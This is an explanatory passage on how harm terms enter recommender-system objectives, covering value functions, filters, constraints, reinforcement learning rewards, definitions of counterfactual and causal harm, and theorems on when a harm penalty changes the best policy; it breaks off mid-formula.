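# Harm terms in recommender systems: whether penalising harm changes what the system learns, and how harm can be measured

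## How a recommender's objective works and where a harm term enters

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as posts, videos, songs, news stories or products, for a particular user, usually without the user having searched for anything. The systems of the mid-1990s relied on ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes how GroupLens, one of the first, asked readers of the Usenet discussion forum to rate posts with a single keystroke and used the ratings of similar readers to predict what each person would like. Few people rate what they read, so designers turned to things users do anyway, such as clicking, buying, commenting and watching. The field calls these actions engagement, and most large platforms now rank their feeds mainly by predictions of them.

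Engagement is an imperfect guide to what a user values. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the examples of someone who replies to a post out of anger or watches addictive videos out of temptation. One remedy is to add a harm term to the recommender's objective, which is the quantity its designers want it to maximise. A harm term lowers an item's score, or the reward used in training, as predicted or measured harm rises. Whether it changes what the system learns to show depends first on where engineers put it.

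### From a pool of items to a ranked feed

Most commercial recommenders share a basic design, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes in simplified form. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, possibly billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Ranking scores each candidate and keeps those with the highest scores. Finally, re-ranking compares the remaining items with one another, for instance to stop a single topic from filling the screen. Platforms use several stages because running their best model on a billion items would take too long while a user waits. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) also describes this design as typical of large services, with each successive stage using a more computationally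 demanding model to score fewer items.

Meta (2023) has published an account of how this works in Explore, the part of Instagram that shows posts from accounts a user does not follow. Retrieval uses a pair of neural networks, one for users and one for items, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training brings a user's numbers close to those of the items that user engages with, so that finding candidates becomes a search for nearby items. A light model then sorts thousands of candidates, and a heavy model takes the best 100 and predicts, for this user and each item, the probability of several reactions: a click, a like, a tap on "see less". A formula combines the predictions into one number:

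score = a × p₁ + b × p₂ − c × p₃ + …

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the predicted probabilities of a click, a like and a tap on "see less", and a, b and c are their weights. This formula is the value function, which Meta calls the "value model". The probabilities come from a model trained on past behaviour, while people or a tuning procedure choose the weights. The part of the system that learns is therefore separate from the part that determines how much each outcome counts.

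The formula also subtracts a term for taps on "see less". If such a tap counts as a harm proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for harm, then Instagram's Explore already had a harm term in 2023. The online shop's value function in *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) has no such term. It is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of a click, an addition to the basket and a purchase, plus a score for how well the product matches the query. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, but that the full algorithm often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. The paper came out of a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and several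 research institutions.

The actual weights are unusually easy to see at X, formerly Twitter. X (2026) explained in May that its "For You" feed multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights on blocking, muting and reporting. It released the working values on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk-through of the code written after an AI-assisted reading of the repository, gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. These weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, and the formula does not count reports that other people have filed, so people who divided 234 by 0.5 were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting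 it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report takes away 0.023, so a very large harm weight may only be making up for the rarity of the event it multiplies.

### What platforms measure

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several kinds of measurement that can be used in an objective. Engagement is an action by a user on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. Retention describes the user rather than the item. It measures whether people keep choosing to come back, for example through the number active on a given day or in a given month. Its opposite is churn, the share of users who leave.

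A quality score rates an item without regard to who is looking at it. The score can come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their labels or a fixed rule, and it can measure something good (informativeness) or something bad (toxicity, spam, nudity). In an item-level survey, users are asked about one item, such as whether a post was worth their time. In a user-level survey, they are asked about their experience of the platform as a whole, or about their attitudes or wellbeing. User controls are the buttons and settings people use to change what they see, such as "see less", block or mute a word. The same paper also classes reporting a post as a control, even though a report does not always affect what the reporting user sees next.

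These measurements yield very different amounts of data. Every session produces engagement data, but company participants at Partnership on AI's 2020 workshop said that only one or two percent of their users ever adjusted a control. Surveys reach a small sample, so platforms train a model to predict how any user would answer the survey question about any item. Partnership on AI notes that this prediction can go into the value function alongside predicted clicks and likes. A predicted survey answer, a predicted report and a toxicity score can therefore all serve as harm proxies in the same formula, though some are much better proxies than others.

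### Four levels of objective

People who say that a platform "maximises engagement" may mean any of four objectives named by Cunningham and colleagues. The topline objective is the overall goal of a company or team, expressed in aggregate figures such as daily active users, revenue, or the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. The holdback objective measures a team's work over six to twelve months by comparing users who received its changes with a randomly chosen holdout group who did not. The launch objective is the set of metrics used to decide whether a particular change goes live, usually after an experiment of one or two weeks. The value function objective is the ranking formula itself, which contains only quantities that a computer can predict for one user and one item at the time of ranking.

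A company can account for harm at one level and not at another. It may have a topline goal of fewer views of rule-breaking posts and still rank by a formula with no harm term. The goal then affects ranking only through the changes that staff choose to build and approve. The levels also suit different measurements. A question about wellbeing over the past month does not fit naturally in the value function, because the answer is not about any single post, but it does suit a comparison with a holdout. A two-week launch test can miss an effect that takes half a year to appear.

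### Five places where harm can enter

The bluntest method is a filter, which removes an item. Before it makes its predictions, Instagram's system for choosing the next short video removes content that Meta considers unfit to recommend, according to Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*. X applies some of its filters after ranking. It selects 50 posts to show 35, which leaves 15 spare in case some fail the visibility check. X keeps secret the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, so outsiders can see only part of that check. The ranking models don't need to learn anything for a filter to work, but a filter uses a threshold, and a post that falls just short of it competes as if it were harmless.

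A penalty in the value function is more gradual. Engineers multiply a harm prediction by a weight, usually written as λ (lambda) in this literature, and subtract the product from the score, without changing the underlying models. *First, do no harm* (2026), which deals with suicide-related material, takes affinity scores from a standard recommendation model and penalises or rewards them according to the user's mental state. It does this in an extra layer that would work on top of any other model. In such a design, the harm term changes the ranking immediately but leaves the click predictions the same. An item that the user is likely to click and that is likely to hurt them keeps its high predicted click rate but ranks lower.

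The new ranking later affects what the models learn. Meta retrains its ranking networks as often as every hour on fresh data, which only records what users did with the posts they saw. When a penalty pushes some kind of post down, the models therefore get fewer examples of how people react to it. Meta also trains its light first-stage model to predict which items the heavy second stage will rank at the top. If that placement reflects the penalty, the first-stage model learns to leave penalised items out, even though nobody added harm to its training target. On X, a changed feed affects predictions even before retraining, because it alters the user's recent likes, replies and reposts, which the ranking model takes as input.

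Changing a weight can have large effects even when no harm term is added to the formula. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the prediction of replies had been the biggest reason users saw ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. X then gave that prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and he said ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. He offered no data. His multiplier also seems inconsistent with the published code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that, for original posts between people who follow each other, the code adds a bonus of 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

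Harm can also enter as a constraint rather than a penalty. Engineers look for the settings that give the most engagement while keeping some measure of harm below a cap. Meta tunes Explore this way. Staff choose one metric to improve and set limits on how much certain others may worsen, and an automatic search tries combinations of weights on live users. If one of the limited metrics measures harm, the search will settle on different weights. Here too, the prediction models change only through the data that follows. A cap on average harm can still leave a few people heavily exposed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change at YouTube that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it.

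Including a harm term in training directly changes what the system learns. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters to reduce a number called a loss or increase one called a reward. In the designs above, the loss measures only how accurately the model predicts clicks or reports. A model trained to predict reports learns about harm but doesn't learn to avoid it; the system avoids harm because the value function subtracts the predicted reports. In reinforcement learning, the system instead learns a policy, a rule for choosing what to show, by trying out choices and collecting rewards. If the reward is clicks minus λ times harm, the harm term changes the policy itself. When the reward adds up over a whole session or longer, the policy can also learn to avoid an innocuous item that tends to lead to a harmful one, which a score for a single item would miss. Partnership on AI suggests survey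 answers as a possible reward, and would have platforms pay a panel of users to answer a question every day to provide enough training data. A policy is harder to adjust than a value function, because changing λ in the reward generally means training the policy again, while an engineer can edit a weight in a value function in a minute.

The last place a harm term can enter is a check before launch. Staff run an experiment, look at harm alongside engagement, and decide whether the change goes live. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, describe how people inside a company negotiate when one metric rises and another falls, then set numeric "guardrails" that limit how far later changes may undo a gain. The organisation learns from this process, but the recommender never receives harm as a signal. It changes only because people keep some versions and discard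 others.

### Three items and one weight

To see what λ does, suppose an item's score is its click probability minus λ times its harm probability. Item A has a click probability of 0.30 and a harm probability of 0.20, item B has 0.25 and 0.02, and item C has 0.10 and 0.01.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.100 | A, B, C |
| 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.248 | 0.099 | A, B, C |
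| 0.3 | 0.240 | 0.244 | 0.097 | B, A, C |
| 1.1 | 0.080 | 0.228 | 0.089 | B, C, A |
| 16 | −2.900 | −0.070 | −0.060 | C, B, A |

At λ = 0.1 the harm term lowers every score, but the user sees the same feed. B overtakes A once 0.25 − 0.02λ exceeds 0.30 − 0.20λ, which happens when λ passes 0.05/0.18, or about 0.28. In general, two items switch order when λ passes the difference in their click probabilities divided by the difference in their harm probabilities. This ratio is the number of clicks the platform gives up for each harmful event it avoids. Showing B instead of A a thousand times loses 50 clicks and avoids 180 harmful events, or about 0.28 clicks lost per event avoided. If the screen has room for two items, the switch only reverses the order of A and B, and A stays in view until C overtakes it at a λ of about 1.05.

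The other methods treat the same items differently. A filter that removes everything with a harm probability above 0.15 removes A, however much people click on it, and one set at 0.25 removes nothing. If there is a single slot and average harm may not exceed 0.05, showing A one time in six and B the rest of the time gets the most clicks. A fixed penalty can produce that mixture only when the two items tie exactly. Loosening the cap would add clicks, again at a rate of 0.28 per unit of harm.

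These values of λ depend on the units. If a classifier reported harm on a scale from 0 to 100, the switch between A and B would come at λ = 0.0028. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026), which ranks products in an online shop by predicted engagement and carbon footprint, puts both quantities on a common scale before combining them, so that a given λ has a comparable effect for different users, items and models. At λ = 0, its formula returns the original ranking.

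A harm term can reorder two items only when the one that attracts more engagement also does more harm, and then only when λ is large enough. If A's harm probability were 0.01 instead of 0.20, A would rank above B at every positive λ. If all three items were equally harmful, the penalty would lower their scores by the same amount and leave the order unchanged. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) proves that, for a platform that never recommends harmful items to users with fixed tastes, a harm penalty leaves the best policy the same at any λ.

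On real platforms, raising engagement and avoiding harm often conflict. Many participants in the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues had found that items with higher predicted engagement scored lower on quality, especially among political and health-related posts, though not everywhere. It is hard to tell from a platform's own logs how strong this relationship is. A feed that already ranks by both engagement and quality will show a low-quality post only if it is very engaging, and a dull post only if its quality is high. Engagement and quality will therefore look negatively related among the posts that users saw, even if they are unrelated in the full pool.

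## Defining harm so that a system can optimise against it

The three items in the example above came with harm probabilities. A real system has to estimate them, and its designers must first decide what counts as harm. Someone who watches short videos for two hours and goes to bed late may be worse off than if she had read a book, but better off than if she had spent the evening on another app. Whether the feed harmed her depends on which comparison is right. It also depends on whether one evening is long enough to judge by, how her lost sleep weighs against other users' enjoyment, and whether she or someone else does the judging.

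### Harm as a comparison

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Whether she would have been better off depends on what would have happened instead, so they compare the action with a specific default action. For a new medicine the default might be a placebo, and for a doctor accused of negligence it would be standard care.

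Let a be the action taken, ā the default action, x the circumstances and y the outcome. U is the user's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her. For a finite list of possible outcomes, the harm done is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have led to. Each term is the utility she would have gained, or zero if she would have been no better off, weighted by the probability of y* given what actually happened. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

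Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, yet they say doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. Everyone who dies under Treatment 1 would also have died untreated. Half of the people killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1 if death counts as 0 and survival as 1.

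The system then maximises U − λh, where U is utility, h is the harm measure and λ is the weight on harm. An action's average utility relative to the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. The system will therefore accept extra harm only if the extra benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large.

### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline for measuring a recommender's harm is no recommendation, but using it requires an assumption about what the user would do instead. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* includes a model with harmless recommendations and fixed tastes, in which harm means that the user ignores the platform's suggestions and picks a harmful item elsewhere. Any suggestion the user might click makes this less likely, so the platform can only reduce harm compared with recommending nothing. This conclusion depends on a perfect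 filter and on a user who would otherwise search the whole internet.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) raise a different objection to using inaction as the default: a hospital that treated no patients would count as harming nobody. By the same reasoning, a platform could reduce its measured harm to zero by switching off recommendations, even if users then missed a flood warning.

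A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows, is a more practical baseline because a platform can serve it to a randomly chosen group. But Richens and colleagues prove that the default action always has zero expected harm under the formula. If a user follows accounts that promote starvation diets, the chronological feed will show her those posts and still count as harmless. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern raise the same objection in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), using the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient with a rare and severe allergy to it. The doctor followed the default, so the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues would answer by asking a different question, with no treatment as the default. That works for judging a past case, but a system in training needs a baseline before it acts.

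Comparing users with their own earlier state requires no second group. A platform could ask them how they feel when they join and again six months later. But a student's mood may fall because of exams, and a simple before-and-after measure would count that as harm caused by the feed. Richens and colleagues make this criticism of definitions that treat any loss as harm, whatever its cause.

The standard for measuring harm can also depend on what a person is used to. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay on a medicine, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that restores full health, with a utility of 1, but kills with a small probability p. If full health is the standard, the medicine does 0.5 of harm and the operation does an expected harm of p, so the operation looks better. If the patient has lived with the medicine for years and 0.5 is the standard, the medicine does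 no harm and the operation does an expected harm of 0.5p. It is similarly unclear whether a long-time user's present state should be the standard, since the platform may have helped to produce it.

The last candidate is the set of preferences the user would have developed without the system, which changes how outcomes are scored as well as what they are compared with. Suppose she would have gone on rating gardening videos 5 and conspiracy videos 1, but after a year of recommendations she rates them the other way round. A feed full of conspiracy videos scores 5 by her new tastes and 1 by the tastes she would have had. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* reviews work arguing that a recommender that shifts preferences may be manipulating people. Richens and colleagues point to one remedy, which is to credit a system only for the feedback a recommendation gets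 directly, and not for feedback it gets by first changing what the user likes. Tastes also change without a recommender, so her old preferences only roughly match the ones she would have now if she had never used the system. Nobody can observe those preferences, so a designer who wants to train against preference shifts has to model them.

### Harm as something an action causes

Any comparison with a default can miss harm when the same misfortune would have happened anyway. Suppose a feed shows a teenager a video about self-harm that he would otherwise have found by searching an hour later. He would have been no better off without the recommendation, so by the simple comparison it did not harm him. Philosophers call this preemption. Beckers and colleagues illustrate it with a man who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. They argue that the heart attack still harmed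 him.

Their own definition has two main conditions. The person's outcome must be worse than a default level of wellbeing, and the action, compared with some alternative, must have caused that outcome instead of a better one. When testing for causation, the analyst may hold other events as they actually were. The teenager did not find the video by searching, and if that is held fixed, he would not have seen it without the recommendation, so the recommendation harmed him. What they call strict harm also excludes cases in which the alternative would have turned out even worse.

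The default level also separates harm from a failure to help. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a country where tips are unusual. On this view, a dull feed harms nobody unless its users had some claim to a better one. Because the default is a level of wellbeing and not an action, even the standard feed can do harm if it leaves users below that level.

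The amount of harm is the gap between the actual outcome and either the default level or the best alternative, whichever is lower. This definition changes the figures for the two treatments considerably. If a cure is the default, Beckers and colleagues find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die under it and four-fifths of those would have survived on Treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills, including those the disease would have killed.

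Richens and colleagues reply that this definition counts too many cases as harm. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, whom a sniper then shoots. Had the officer tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. The definition lets the analyst hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire, which implies that the officer harmed a man he could not have saved. Richens and colleagues instead handle preemption by counting only effects that travel along chosen causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to pick the paths that produce the desired answer.

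Deciding whether harm occurred under the causal definition can also take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The paper that proposes the definition predicts that practical cases will be small, but a feed that chooses among thousands of posts many times a day is a large one. The simpler comparison therefore suits ranking better, although a default level of wellbeing is worth keeping alongside it as a check on the baseline feed.

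### Why less harm is not the same as higher average wellbeing

Suppose policy X gives every user +1 in wellbeing, while policy Y gives 90% of users +2 and the other 10% −8. Both average +1, since 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1, so a system that maximises the average would score them equally. If every user would have had 0 under the baseline, X does no harm and Y does 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Any positive weight λ on harm then ranks X first. If Y instead gave the 90% +3, its average would be 1.9, and it would rank first for any λ below 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

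*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the share of people who lose the "harm rate" and how much they lose the "harm value". Both depend on the baseline. Against a baseline of 0, Y has a harm rate of 10% and a harm value of 0.8.

| Every user's wellbeing under the baseline | Expected harm of X | Expected harm of Y |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.9 |
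| +2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the baseline is +2, nobody does better than it under either policy. Expected harm is then the baseline minus the average, and the penalty no longer separates X from Y. A designer who sets a very demanding baseline to be strict about harm may therefore end up ranking policies by their average.

A penalty on harm also differs from a penalty on risk. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages a volatile investment and finds a trade certain to add $10. An assistant that penalises variation in returns never picks this trade, because the trade does not change the variation, and the assistant may even cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers the expected return, because it does not count ordinary market losses as harm it caused.

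Harm can sometimes be reduced a lot while lowering average wellbeing only a little. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, Richens and colleagues find that a dose slightly below the most effective one cuts expected harm by 90% and loses only 2% of the benefit. Near the most effective dose, increasing the dose helps the average patient little but raises the risk of making someone worse. The harm figures come from the fitted model because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

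Richens and colleagues also prove a stronger result about "factual" objectives, which depend only on the circumstances, the action and what then happened. Clicks, survey answers and ordinary training rewards are all factual. For any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a system that maximises it choose a needlessly harmful action, even if the system retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another would have done less harm and given at least as much utility on average. They assume at least two alternatives to the default and some overlap between how well each can turn out.

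The argument uses two worlds in which each action gives the same distribution of outcomes. In one, an action hurts mostly people who would have been fine under the default; in the other, it hurts mostly people who would have fared badly anyway. A factual objective gives each action the same value in both worlds, so it leads to the same choice, which is wrong in one of them. The theorem shows that such a change between worlds exists for every factual objective, but not that a recommender trained on clicks or surveys will encounter one.

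### What an experiment can reveal about individual harm

Those two worlds would also look the same in a platform's experiments. Suppose 20% of users would feel low on a ranked feed and 20% would on a chronological one. Ranking harms nobody if these are the same people, but if they are different people, it harms 20% and helps another 20%. A randomised test measures each group's outcomes, but not how any one user would have fared on both feeds.

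Without a causal model, the test therefore gives only a range for the share harmed, here from 0 to 20%. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper end of such a range in the penalty. The system is then at least as cautious as intended, but it will also reject some harmless changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to a baseline decision and, similarly, can only approximate an AI system's own estimate of that harm from data.

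In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object to counting the people harmed even when the range is informative. In their invented example, one-sixth of patients with latent tuberculosis die if untreated and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

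Compared with no treatment, the strong drug harms between a third and a half of patients, so it helps at least as many as it harms. The weak drug also helps at least as many as it harms when compared with the strong drug. Yet compared with no treatment, the weak drug harms at least two-thirds of patients. A company that judged each new feed by the number of users harmed relative to the last one could likewise approve every change and end up with a feed that harms most users relative to the original.

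The circle arises because the count treats small and large losses alike. Sawant and Stensrud would instead compare average utilities, which a randomised trial can estimate and which always give a consistent order. That order depends on the utility scale. They give two scales that agree on which outcomes are better but rank the three options in opposite orders. Averages also do not distinguish X from Y. The penalty of Richens and colleagues takes the size of each loss into account, and it avoids the circle if a company adopts a new feed only when the benefit exceeds 1 + λ times the harm. Every feed adopted under this rule raises average utility, so the company can never return to the feed it started with.

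### From a single post to a whole society

A definition also needs to specify whether harm is assessed for a single item, a session or a longer period. A video that teaches a method of suicide can do harm by itself. One diet video is usually harmless, but forty in an evening may not be. Lost sleep or a slow drift into an extreme movement may show up only over months.

The baseline for measuring harm depends on whether the unit is a post, a session or a year of use. If a platform withholds one post, the next post in the ranking takes its place. If it withholds a session, the user does something else for half an hour. Over a year without recommendations, she might have different habits and friends. A harm estimate for one post therefore cannot simply be multiplied by the number of posts to give the harm of a year's use.

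A harm penalty can miss delayed harm even in reinforcement learning, where rewards accumulate over time. Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the reward at each step, where h compares the chosen action with the default action from the user's current state. Suppose tonight's videos keep a user up and the damage shows only tomorrow, when she is in a bad mood whatever the feed offers. Tomorrow's comparison starts from that bad mood, so h is zero. The lost sleep still lowers the total reward, but the harm weight λ never applies to it. The definitions in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* also refer to a single time step and the current state. To give delayed harm its full weight, designers would have to compare whole courses of use.

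Some harms do not fall on the user. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* points to work on representational and allocative harms, which concern how a system portrays groups and how it distributes opportunities. A feed might show well-paid jobs mostly to men while every man and woman using it is content. Effects on public debate are also hard to detect by comparing individual users. Someone on a chronological feed still reads posts by people who write for the ranked feed, so the comparison group is partly exposed to the effect.

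### Adding up harm across users

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users and two possible policies. The first gives every user one harmful exposure. The second gives 20 users 45 exposures each and everyone else none.

| | One exposure each | 45 each for 20 users |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Average per user | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average among the worst-off 2% | 1 | 45 |
| Users exposed at all | 1,000 | 20 |

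The second policy does better on average, and the first does better for the worst-off 2%. The first does better for any worst-off group smaller than 90% of users, so the group's exact size hardly matters here. How exposure turns into harm matters much more. If one exposure does nothing and the damage begins at ten, the first policy harms nobody and the second harms 20 people. If a single exposure does all the damage, the first harms 1,000. A platform that trains its system to protect the worst-off, or just to lower the average, assumes something about this relationship whether or not anyone has studied it.

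Beckers and colleagues object to adding up harm across people because a sum counts each unit of harm equally, no matter who bears it. They propose a fixed extra penalty whenever a group's average harm exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin. The 20 users described above have an average of 45 exposures, compared with 0.9 for everyone. With a margin of 10, any penalty above 100 would cancel the second policy's advantage in total exposures. Designers have to list the protected groups in advance, and people who are vulnerable to one kind of post may not be on the list. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every very small set of people, which would also protect individuals.

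They also consider how people judge small risks. In one example, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, yet most people drive at the limit and want a driverless car to do the same. A weighting function that treats such small chances as zero would reproduce this preference, but it would work poorly for a large platform, where a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each of 100 million daily visits would harm about 100 people a day.

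### Whose judgement counts

All of these calculations need a utility, which someone has to supply. Richens and colleagues use the preferences of the person affected, while Beckers and colleagues leave the choice open. They note that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, the analyst may prefer to use the parent's idea of what is good for the child. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* uses IMDb's parental guidelines to define harm in its film experiment, so the judgement comes from neither the user nor the platform.

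A user's immediate judgment is the easiest to collect, but someone who has just watched a gripping video at 2 a.m. may judge it differently the next morning. Asking later gives her time to notice the harm it did, though she may no longer remember the video. If the feed has changed her tastes, reflection may not help either, because she will judge the video by her new tastes.

An expert can apply one standard to everyone and recognise dangers that users don't see. But that standard may fit individuals badly, since a frank account of recovery from an eating disorder could comfort one reader and prompt another to relapse. Legal rules can protect people who never use the platform, such as the target of a harassment campaign. They work better for clear categories, which a platform can filter, than for a gradual loss of sleep. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful"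 in the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Stakeholders had told the Commission that "harm" needed a definition.

Whoever judges the harm often also chooses the baseline. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies because a diagnostic system missed a tumour that a human doctor would probably have found. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would have achieved. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under the policy of using it. They can disagree about whether the system harmed the patient even if they agree on all the facts of the case.

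## Theory: when a harm penalty changes the best policy

Whether a harm penalty changes what a recommender should show depends on how users come to harm. Small mathematical models make the conditions explicit. The clearest case of a penalty with no effect is in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, which Jerry Chee and five colleagues, three of them at Meta, presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2024.

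### A penalty that changes nothing

Chee and colleagues' model assumes a perfect filter, so the platform shows the user up to k items, all harmless. Each item has a score for how much she likes it, and raising the total score of the items shown never makes her less likely to pick one of them. If she rejects them all, she chooses from the whole internet, including harmful items, with a probability proportional to each item's score.

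Let p be the probability that she accepts a recommendation, and q the share of her own choices that are harmful. Harm then has probability (1 − p)q, and the platform's objective is

p − λ(1 − p)q = p − λq + λqp = (1 + λq)p − λq

The user's tastes and the supply of harmful material determine q, so the platform can change only p. Since 1 + λq is positive, the policy with the highest p is best whatever the value of λ. That policy shows the k items with the highest scores, as would a platform that cared only about clicks. This is the paper's Theorem 1.

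With q = 0.1 and λ = 100, the objective is 11p − 10. A policy with p = 0.8 scores −1.2 and one with p = 0.7 scores −2.3. Without the penalty they would score 0.8 and 0.7. The penalty makes the gap eleven times as wide but does not change their order, because the policy that attracts more clicks also leads to harm less often (2% of the time, against 3%). A team that added such a term would see its objective change and might think the system had begun to account for harm, though it was still maximising clicks.

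The theorem also covers platforms that include each item at random, with k limiting only the average number shown. The proof for this case requires diminishing returns, meaning that each equal addition to the total score raises p by less than the one before. The multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose among options, meets this condition.

### When tastes drift

The penalty starts to matter once tastes respond to what people consume. Chee and colleagues describe a user's tastes by a list of numbers, u, and each item by a list of the same length, x. The better the two match, the higher the item's score. After each choice her tastes become, on average,

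u(t+1) = βu₀ + αx(t) + (1 − α − β)u(t)

Here u₀ stands for her original tastes and x(t) for the item she has just consumed. α measures how strongly consuming an item shifts her tastes towards it, and β measures how strongly her tastes tend to return to u₀. Harmful and harmless items can have different values of α.

Over time these pulls can balance at a stationary profile, a set of tastes that the next step leaves unchanged on average. If tastes were a single number, a user who began at 0 and only consumed items at 1 would settle at α/(α + β). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, that is about 0.77. With the same α and a stronger pull back of β = 0.5, it is 0.5.

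The platform now maximises clicks minus λ times harm at the stationary profile. The objective is still p − λ(1 − p)q, but q now depends on the policy, because months of recommendations affect what the user looks for when she leaves the feed. Suppose the platform can show her either dieting videos or cooking videos, all of them harmless. She accepts the dieting videos 80% of the time, but they shape her tastes so that 10% of her own choices are harmful. She accepts the cooking videos 70% of the time, and with them only 2% of her own choices are harmful. The dieting videos score 0.8 − 0.02λ and the cooking videos 0.7 − 0.006λ, so the cooking videos are the better choice once λ exceeds about 7. At λ = 100, the dieting videos score −1.2 and the cooking videos 0.1.

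Alternating optimisation, a natural way of solving this problem, is also unaffected by the harm weight λ. The algorithm finds the best policy for the user's current tastes, treating them as fixed. It then works out where her tastes would settle under that policy, finds the best policy for those tastes, and repeats. By Theorem 1, the best policy for fixed tastes is the same for every λ, so the whole sequence of policies is the same too, even though the algorithm accounts for both drift and harm. A platform that regularly retrains on fresh data and ranks by the latest predicted tastes follows much the same loop.

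Theorem 3 shows that alternating optimisation can stop at a recommendation that leads to much more harm than an available alternative. The proof uses one recommendation slot, one harmful item and two harmless ones. The first harmless item, the lookalike, suits the user's original tastes slightly better but otherwise resembles the harmful item. The second suits her almost as well and is otherwise the harmful item's opposite. Alternating optimisation recommends the lookalike, which moves her tastes towards it and so towards the harmful item. The lookalike still ranks first, so the algorithm stops. When she chooses for herself, she now picks the harmful item about half the time. If the platform had recommended the second harmless item, she would have accepted it about as often and almost never sought out the harmful one.

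If she accepts 80% of recommendations either way, the lookalike leads to harm 10% of the time and the alternative almost never. The algorithm's choice then falls short on the objective by about 10 at λ = 100 and by about 100 at λ = 1,000. The paper calls alternating optimisation arbitrarily suboptimal because this shortfall grows with λ, which has no upper limit, although the probability of harm can never exceed 1.

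Chee and colleagues propose a method that calculates how a small change in the policy would shift the stationary profile, and uses this to decide which way to adjust the policy. The method may stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. In a simulation with film data, it still did better on average than alternating optimisation.

The theory of drift is less well supported than Theorem 1. Chee and colleagues prove that a user has exactly one stationary profile only if the item and user profiles are small enough. With 100 items, 12 numbers per profile and the rates they use for films, this condition implies that the starting scores of a user's favourite and least favourite items differ by less than 0.1%. They suggest rescaling the profiles to satisfy the condition, but this leaves the starting scores unchanged, so it cannot work for a user with stronger preferences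 than that. Tastes still settled in all their simulations, even without the guarantee. The objective also does not count any harm done before tastes settle.

### When harm gets past the filter

Real filters miss things, and Theorem 1 fails if they miss more in some items than in others. Let h be the chance that an accepted recommendation does harm. The objective becomes

p − λ[ph + (1 − p)q] = [1 + λ(q − h)]p − λq

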